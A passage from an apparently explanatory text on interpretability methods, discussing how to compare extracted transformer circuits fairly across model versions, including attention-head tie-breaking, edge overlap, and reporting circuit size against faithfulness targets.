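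But fixing the number of components can force an arbitrary choice among them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared two versions of a transformer trained to predict the next step of short logical proofs, one dense and one in which 75% of the weights are zero. The ten top-ranked attention heads overlapped strongly between the versions when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. Taking exactly ten heads required choosing among heads with equal scores, and the fixed rule probably tended to make the same choice in both versions.

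Sheng and Fu also compared groups of connections between components. The overlap between these groups was low and sometimes close to a random baseline, so comparing only the heads would have overstated how much the two circuits had in common.

Comparing circuits at a fixed size also doesn't show how complete each one is, so low overlap may only mean that one circuit is incomplete. If no circuit tested for a model reaches 85% faithfulness, the table can give the highest faithfulness reached and the largest circuit tested instead of a blank cell. Readers then know that the size needed to reach 85% is unknown but greater than, say, 5% of the edges.

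Researchers can report comparisons at equal faithfulness and at equal size from the same ranking. For Llama's animacy circuits, the two comparisons together show that Jaccard similarity at equal faithfulness is low mainly because the circuits differ in size, and that the two rankings still differ considerably at equal size. For models from different families, where overlap isn't available, researchers can instead report circuit size at several faithfulness targets, as both a count and a share, and faithfulness at several fixed shares.
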